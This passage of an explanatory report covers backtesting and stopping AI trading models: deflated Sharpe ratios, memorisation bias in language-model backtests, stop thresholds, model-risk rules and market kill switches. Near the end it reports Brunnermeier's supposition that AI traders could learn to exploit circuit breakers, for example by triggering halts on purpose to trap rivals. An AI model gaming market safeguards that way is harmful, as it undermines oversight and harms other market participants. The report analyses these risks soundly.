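standard deviations above zero. Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 32 strategies, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.86 + 0.577 × 2.27 = 2.10. Multiplying by 0.67 gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.40. The reported 2.08 is higher, but much less impressive than it would be for a single strategy chosen in advance.

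The 32 variants were not independent, however. Four had exactly the same return and Sharpe ratio, and another seven came very close, probably because all eleven held strategy 3 almost all the time. The three that lost 5.1% may also be copies of each other. If every pair of variants has a correlation of ρ, the expected best Sharpe ratio is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent variants.

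| Variants without skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 32 independent | 1.40 |
| 10 independent | 1.05 |
| 5 independent | 0.80 |
| 32 with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 32 with a correlation of 0.9 | 0.44 |

Dependence therefore makes the agent's result look better. But the table assumes that an unskilled variant earns nothing on average, whereas one that just held strategy 3 had a ratio of 0.53. If unskilled variants had a true ratio of 0.5, every figure in the table would rise by 0.5.

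Four variants used a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in its inputs, and received market context but not the previous allocation. All four returned between 8.0% and 8.8% and ranked among the top five. Luck doesn't easily explain this, so the design probably had a systematic advantage in the test period. But because the four agents are similar and were tested on the same crash, their results count as only one success in a crisis.

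Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the comparison with luck into a probability. If SR is the measured ratio, SR₀ the expected best ratio without skill and n the number of returns, then

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SR and SR₀ must be daily figures if the returns are daily. Skewness is negative when large losses outweigh large gains, and kurtosis rises above its normal value of 3 when extreme days are common. Both usually increase the uncertainty of a strategy that performs well in calm markets and badly in a crash.

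The agent's annual Sharpe ratios of 2.08 and 1.40 equal 0.131 and 0.088 a day, and the test covers about 567 trading days. If returns are normally distributed, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 84%, compared with 99.9% for a single strategy chosen in advance. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20, it falls to 81%. Under normal returns, the agent reaches the conventional 95% threshold only if its 32 variants count as eight or fewer independent ones.

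The calculation used a theoretical standard deviation of 0.67 for the Sharpe ratios. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) instead uses the actual standard deviation across trials, which is about 0.6 for the 29 variants with a reported ratio. A tester can estimate the number of independent trials by grouping variants with similar returns, but has to include unpublished ones.

Harvey (2013) proposes a related correction, which reduces a reported Sharpe ratio according to the number of strategies tested. The course chapter *Backtesting and Validation* describes another check, the probability of backtest overfitting. The tester divides the data into blocks, chooses the best variant on half of them, and sees whether it falls below the median of all variants on the other half. The tester repeats this for every possible split, and the probability is the share of splits in which the chosen variant falls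 below the median. If the data contain only one crash, short enough to fit inside a block, the crash is never in both halves, so the check can't show whether a variant that did well in that crash would do well in another.

Benhamou and colleagues wrote that their agent had benefited from an almost unique event, and called a general conclusion "premature and beyond reason at this stage".

### Later tests of similar agents

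Two of the researchers, Benhamou and Saltiel, then tested agents over longer periods. The agent in *Time your hedge with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2020) chose among four hedges for a world stock index and could use leverage of up to 3. The team ran 14 walk-forward tests, one for each year from 2007 to 2020, with the last ending in June 2020.

Over the final five years, the agent returned 16.4% a year, compared with 9.2% for the index alone, and its largest drawdown was 27%, compared with 34% for the index. A simple rule that held the previous year's worst hedge had a drawdown of only 15%, but it returned 7.0%. The agent's advantage over another simple rule, which held the previous year's best hedge, came mostly between 2018 and 2020. The longer test included the 2008 crisis, but most of the evidence that the agent could beat this rule still came from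 those same few years.

The study also measured the effect of trading one day after seeing the prices, as most asset managers have to. The delay cut the best variant's total performance from 193.8% to 81.8%. All four variants without market context made money when they could trade at once but lost money with the delay. The paper appears to include the team's first agent among earlier work that assumed immediate trading, so the 8.8% return may overstate what a firm that needs a day to act would earn.

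*Bridging the gap between Markowitz planning and deep reinforcement learning* (2020) used the same index, hedges and test years. Its agent returned 17.0% a year over the last five years but had a drawdown of 27%, compared with 19% for risk parity, which spreads risk equally across the hedges. During the pandemic crash, the agent lowered its leverage from 3 to 2, while the traditional methods kept theirs at 3. A fairer test would let the traditional methods reduce leverage when volatility rises.

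*Adaptive learning for financial markets mixing model-based and model-free RL* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2021) presented the most cautious design. Its agent allocated money among nine versions of the volatility rule described above, which differed only in how they forecast volatility. All nine were applied to US government bond futures. The agent beat an equal mix of the nine by about one percentage point a year over the last five years of walk-forward tests that ran from 2014 to 2020. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.65, compared with 0.58 for the mix. Without market context, the agent did no better than the mix.

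The paper reports a t-statistic of 14 for the difference in returns, which would normally rule out chance. But the t-test assumes independent observations, and the researchers compared running averages, each of which shares almost all its data with the one before. The standard error of the gap between two Sharpe ratios over T years is roughly √(2 × (1 − ρ) / T), where ρ is the correlation between the two return series. If ρ is 97%, the lowest correlation between any two of the nine rules, the standard error over five years is 0.11. Even at 99% it is 0.06, so a gap of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one instrument over a fairly short period.

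These studies suggest that market context helps this kind of agent, but they don't establish that the agents can withstand a new crisis. The advantage became small when the benchmark was an equal mix of sensible volatility rules.

### When the model has read about the crisis

A walk-forward test controls the data that a model receives, but it can't remove what a language model learned before the test. A model trained on text up to 2025 has processed many accounts of the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed. In a backtest, it may sell in February 2020 because of those accounts rather than that month's data. This problem is probably worst for crises, because people write so much about them.

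Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu showed in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that language models can recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training cutoff. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not prevent this, nor did hiding identifying details. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a test on data from before the cutoff can't measure forecasting skill, since a correct answer could come from skill or memory. A model that fails to recall a number when asked may still use what it knows about the period.

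Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test whether a model's forecasts draw on outcomes it remembers from its training data. They give the model only a company and a date, and use its answer to estimate the probability that it remembers whether the share price rose or fell. A regression then checks whether the model's forecasts predict returns better when this probability is high. If they do, memory is probably contributing to the forecasts. The test can show that a backtest is contaminated, but it can't show how an uncontaminated model would have performed.

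Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the effect of memory while the model is writing its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice for each word. One run includes the financial data for the decision. The other contains only the company, the date and the task, with an instruction designed to bring out remembered outcomes. FinCAD then calculates

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

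The strength α rises when the model is unusually confident about a particular date, and is zero when its confidence is below its average for that company.

For example, suppose a model can choose only "buy" or "sell". After it reads the data, it scores "buy" 1 point higher than "sell", which gives "buy" a probability of 73%. From memory alone, it scores "buy" 2 points higher. With α at 0.5, the corrected difference is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability of "buy" falls to 62%.

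Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD on five fairly small language models and five very large companies. In backtests covering 2010 to 2020, it cut one model's average return by 67.1%. For the three larger models, it changed the average Sharpe ratio by no more than 0.10 in 2025, after their training data ended. These results are what we would expect if the method removes memory and leaves other abilities intact. In a separate test of eleven models, the rank correlation between their backtest results and their 2025 results rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

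The size of the correction varied between models, and one good year of results after the training cutoff can't show that FinCAD removes all memory of a crisis. The method also needs the model's raw scores for every possible word, which many commercial services don't provide. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) also corrects the scores, using two extra models trained on examples of what to forget and what to retain.

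The FINSABER tests controlled the data given to each strategy, but not what the language model might remember from its training. Such memory should usually have helped the language-model traders. Yet when Li, Kim and colleagues extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks, most of the advantages reported in earlier studies shrank or disappeared. If the traders did benefit from memory, these poor results are even more worrying.

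The cleanest remedy is to test a language model only on events after its training data end, but this leaves very few crises. For a model with training data up to the end of 2025, only two of the nine episodes listed at the start of this report qualify, those of March and July 2026. Using a language model trained only on older text could allow a fair test on earlier crises, but training a separate model for every test year would be expensive.

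Live tests avoid data leakage because the model can't have read about events that haven't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates how well language models estimate economic indicators before the official figures come out. A firm can run a similar test by keeping its model and instructions unchanged, storing every forecast with its date, and scoring the forecasts once the outcomes are known. However, it may have to wait years for a crisis.

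## Deciding when to limit or stop a model

No test before launch can rule out failure in a crisis, so a firm has to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. Stopping the model is the most drastic response and rarely the best one after a single alarm.

### Five responses to an alarm

A firm can widen its safety margins, reduce the amounts at stake, override the model's output, switch to a fallback (a simpler model, a fixed rule or a human decision) or stop the activity. The table shows one workable arrangement, which follows *Model risk management principles for banks* where that guidance gives detail. The guidance comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The job titles and the order of the steps are illustrative.

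| Response | Trigger | Who decides | How the model returns to full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen margins | One drift alarm, or too many outcomes outside the prediction intervals | The model's owner | Margins shrink once coverage is back on target |
| Cut position or loan size | A second alarm, or losses beyond a set limit | Head of trading or lending, or an automatic limit | Size rises in steps while errors stay normal |
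| Override the output | A known cause that the model's inputs leave out | Risk committee | Override ends on a set date, or when its cause does |
| Switch to the fallback | Errors beyond the firm's maximum tolerance | Head of model risk | Model beats the fallback in a parallel run |
| Stop | Fallback also unreliable, or no safe way to trade | Chief risk officer | New validation and formal approval |

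The Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to define triggers and a maximum tolerance for their important models, and to tell owners, users, validators and senior managers promptly when a model breaches them. It also wants banks to consider restricting a model when tests show that a significant breach is likely.

A trading firm that stops its model still has its positions, and a dealer still owes the payout on every option it has sold. Someone has to manage these while the model is off, so even a firm that plans to stop its model needs a fallback for managing them.

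A firm can easily test whether a suspended trading model is fit to use again. It keeps running the model without trading on its forecasts, and compares the results with the fallback's. Simulated trades don't move prices, so this test overstates the performance of a model that makes large trades. Testing is harder for a lender that has stopped lending, because it gets no new repayment data to show whether its model has recovered. The Q-learning investors in the fund-run experiment had the same problem once they had learned to redeem. A lender can avoid this by still making a few loans, chosen at random from applicants it would normally have accepted, though it will wait up to a year for the results.

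### The probability at which stopping pays

As with early-warning alarms, the threshold depends on how the costs of the two kinds of error compare. Stopping pays on average if p, the probability that the model has failed, exceeds

cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + loss avoided).

Suppose a fund's trading model would lose $20 million over the next month if it has failed. Stopping it would then save $18 million after $2 million in trading costs. If the model still works, stopping it would cost $6 million in lost profit and the expense of selling everything and buying it back. Stopping therefore has the lower expected loss when the probability that the model has failed is above 6 / (6 + 18), or 25%. If the failed model would lose $60 million instead, this threshold falls to about 9%.

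The fund also has milder options. The costs below are in millions of dollars over the next month.

| Response | Cost if the model is healthy | Cost if it has failed | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 20 | Below 8% |
| Halve positions | 1 | 8 | 8% to 33% |
| Switch to the fallback | 3 | 4 | 33% to 60% |
| Stop | 6 | 2 | Above 60% |

With the milder options available, the fund should act much sooner but stop much later. This depends on halving having a lower expected cost than the average of running and stopping. If halving had exactly half the effect of stopping, its expected cost would equal that average, so it could never be the cheapest choice. It costs less here because the fund drops its least promising trades first, and because smaller positions are cheaper to sell and keep the fund further from its borrowing limit.

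The fund still has to turn an alarm into a probability. Suppose models like this one fail in 5% of months, and the drift monitor catches 80% of failures but also sounds in 10% of healthy months. After an alarm, the chance that the model has failed is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 30%.

Halving positions then has an expected cost of $3.1 million, compared with $4.8 million for stopping the model and $5.9 million for doing nothing. If a second, equally good monitor also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 77% and the fund should stop the model. The 77% figure assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If they track the same errors, the second alarm adds little evidence.

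A market alarm can change the initial estimate of the probability that the model is failing. If the model fails in 20% of crisis months, a single drift alarm during a crisis raises that probability from 20% to 67%. The firm needs evidence from its own model to support the 20% figure, because the model doesn't always fail in volatile markets.

The estimated crisis probability at which a fund returns to the market should be lower than the one at which it leaves, for example 45% for returning and 60% for leaving. Otherwise, a fund whose estimate hovers around 60% will keep selling and buying back the same positions.

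### Fixed limits or human judgement?

A loss limit set in advance works at any hour and doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake. Without one, the decision to stop a model during a crisis may fall to people who built it or whose pay depends on it, and they can easily find a reason to wait another day. For example, the hedge fund Numerai had a 33% drawdown in 2023. A 10% limit, twice its previous record drawdown, would have prevented about two thirds of it if the fund could have sold its positions at that point.

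In August 2007, by contrast, a loss limit would have made the loss larger. A rule that closed Khandani and Lo's leveraged strategy once it was down 20% for the week would have taken effect on Thursday, a day before the rebound, and the week's loss would have been at least 20% instead of 1.7%. In both cases the losses were far larger than would have been expected from past data, and no drawdown limit could have been used to predict which would reverse.

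People can use information that isn't built into any limit. For example, a manager who knows that several similar funds are selling, or that the government has just announced income support, has good reason to treat an alarm differently. Fixed rules can also become outdated when conditions change. Nobody refitted the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for six years.

Human approval is only useful if the person understands what they are approving. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) describes a dilemma for AI trading. If the system rarely needs approval, it acts unchecked when oversight matters most. If it needs approval often, people start to approve everything. And if nobody can explain a trade, the person who authorises it takes on liability without gaining control. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) also considers it unrealistic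 for a person to check every action of an AI agent.

Cutting positions costs little if the alarm is false, so a limit can do it automatically. A full stop is expensive and hard to reverse, so a person should decide by a set deadline, with the fallback already running. Staff should be free to tighten a limit immediately, but loosening one during a crisis should require approval from someone who doesn't gain from the trades.

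### The damage a stop can do

When the fund calculates the cost of stopping its model, it includes its own missed profits but not the harm to others. It may underestimate even its own costs if other firms stop their models at the same time.

In the forced-selling example, ten funds each have $100 million of stocks and $20 million of capital. If one fund halves its positions, its sales lower the price by 0.5% and it loses about 2% of its capital. If all ten respond to the same alarm, the price falls by 5% and each loses about 19% of its capital. A fund that estimates the cost of a stop from trades on ordinary days will therefore underestimate it and set its threshold too low.

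In lending, the harm falls mostly on borrowers. In the recession example, 6% of the lender's customers defaulted, so stopping all lending would have denied credit to 94 people who would have repaid for every six who would not. Some of those refused might then have defaulted on other debts because they could not refinance. The rise in defaults after Chinese lenders tightened their terms in 2017 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Offering smaller loans or charging higher interest rates does less harm than stopping, although higher payments could cause more defaults.

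### Manual adjustments during the pandemic

Banks often correct a model's output by hand, which they call an overlay or a post-model adjustment. They made many of these during the pandemic, when government support broke the usual link between job losses and default.

An adjustment that helps at first can later cause harm. In the earlier pandemic example, a lender that foresaw the effect of income support could have corrected its model by multiplying every forecast by 0.41. If it had kept this adjustment after support ended, it would have forecast a default rate of 1.1%, when the actual rate was 2.8%.

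A bank therefore needs to set an end date or a condition for removing an adjustment when it first makes it. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks for a justification, criteria for reducing or removing the adjustment, and a trigger for a new validation if the adjustment stays in place too long. Senior managers or a committee should approve adjustments to important models. If a bank keeps making the same adjustment, it should consider whether the model needs rebuilding.

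Outcomes alone can't show whether the pandemic adjustments were good decisions. In spring 2020 nobody knew how long governments would support incomes, so a bank that set aside too much money may still have acted sensibly given what it knew. A fairer test compares the errors of adjusted and unadjusted forecasts over many adjustments. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to report results with and without adjustments and to analyse how the adjustments performed, which would produce the records needed for this test. But its principles took effect only in 2024, and even complete records from the pandemic would cover just one crisis.

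### What the rules require in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, the main US guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since May 2024. The Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) amended a paragraph on implementation but none of the five principles.

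The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing association Leaseurope notes. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| | US guidance | UK principles | EU AI Act |
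|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate required capital | AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals |
| Force | Not enforceable in itself | Supervisor's expectations | Law, with these duties from December 2027 |
| Changed conditions | Part of monitoring | Part of testing and monitoring | Indirectly, through a duty of robustness |
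| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fallback or stop | No fallback; limits on use before validation is complete | Alternative models and limits on use | A way to interrupt the system; backup plans as an option |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected after changes in clients, data or market conditions. If the model doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

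The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that picks trades. It also excludes simple rule-based software, which many firms would use as a fallback. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely without ever testing the rule that takes over when its model fails. The guidance asks banks to consider what happens when several of their models share data or assumptions, but it doesn't cover similar models at different banks.

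The UK principles go furthest on what to do after an alarm. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to test models under plausible changes in the economy and find the conditions under which they still perform acceptably. For models that update themselves, banks should compare the results before and after any large change, including one that builds up gradually. But the principles let each bank choose its own thresholds, and a bank could choose ones that its model almost never breaches. The principles also don't cover hedge funds.

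The AI Act is the only one of the three to refer to a stop button. Its article on human oversight requires that people be able to override a high-risk system's output and halt the system in a safe state, and its article on robustness mentions backup plans. The law firm Cobalt describes monitoring after launch as a continuing duty that needs permanent resources. But the Act was written to protect individuals rather than banks or markets. Its credit-scoring duties don't cover trading models or models that score companies, and they don't apply until December 2027.

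### Stopping AI trading across a whole market

None of these rules helps if many firms' trading models fail together. In a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large price move, while a kill switch would turn the AI systems off.

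Breeden raised this as a research question and didn't propose a rule. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of AI agents lead them to act as a herd. It could also use the simulations to test alternatives to a stop, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. She said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

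A pause in trading is meant to give people time to work out what has happened and start buying. Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes, but expects AI traders to learn to exploit them. The traders might rush to sell before a halt, which would push prices towards the threshold, or trigger a halt on purpose to trap their rivals. He thinks a kill switch could do more harm than the fault it was meant to stop, because it would leave hedges half-finished, set off margin calls and remove the automated market makers that supply most of the liquidity.

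A market-wide stop also needs a trigger. US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, but the index never fell by as much as 3% in a day during the week in August 2007 when quantitative funds suffered their losses. A trigger based on the index would therefore have missed that episode. A trigger based on "faulty AI" would require supervisors to determine within minutes whether a model was faulty, which investigators often can't do even with months of returns.

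In August 2026, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference, Brunnermeier argued for changing the structure of markets in advance. He worries that AI agents may learn to predict people while people can't predict them. He suggests separate trading venues, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue fails, people can still trade on the other. This also makes a kill switch more credible, because regulators can let essential trades move to the open venue. A separate venue also keeps human traders in practice, whereas an unused fallback would decay.

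Brunnermeier concedes that splitting a market makes it less efficient in normal times, because fewer buyers and sellers meet in each part. He thinks stopping a crisis from spreading is worth this loss of efficiency, but the slow venue might be too small to stop one. If it had a tenth of the market's usual capacity, sales that normally lower prices by 1% could lower them by 10%. Because the venues would trade the same assets, a crash in one would also spread to the other unless the regulator kept them apart, and then the same share could have two very different prices. It is also unclear how a venue for people could exclude traders who follow an AI system on another screen.

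Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks. He does not estimate what segmentation would cost, so his argument supports testing the idea in simulations like the Bank of England's before any regulator splits a real market.

A single firm can apply the same idea much more cheaply by sending a small share of its ordinary decisions through its fallback. In the fund example, the fallback costs $3 million a month more than a healthy model, so using it for 5% of trades would cost about $150,000 a month. The staff would stay in practice, and the fund would know how well its fallback performs before it has to rely on it.
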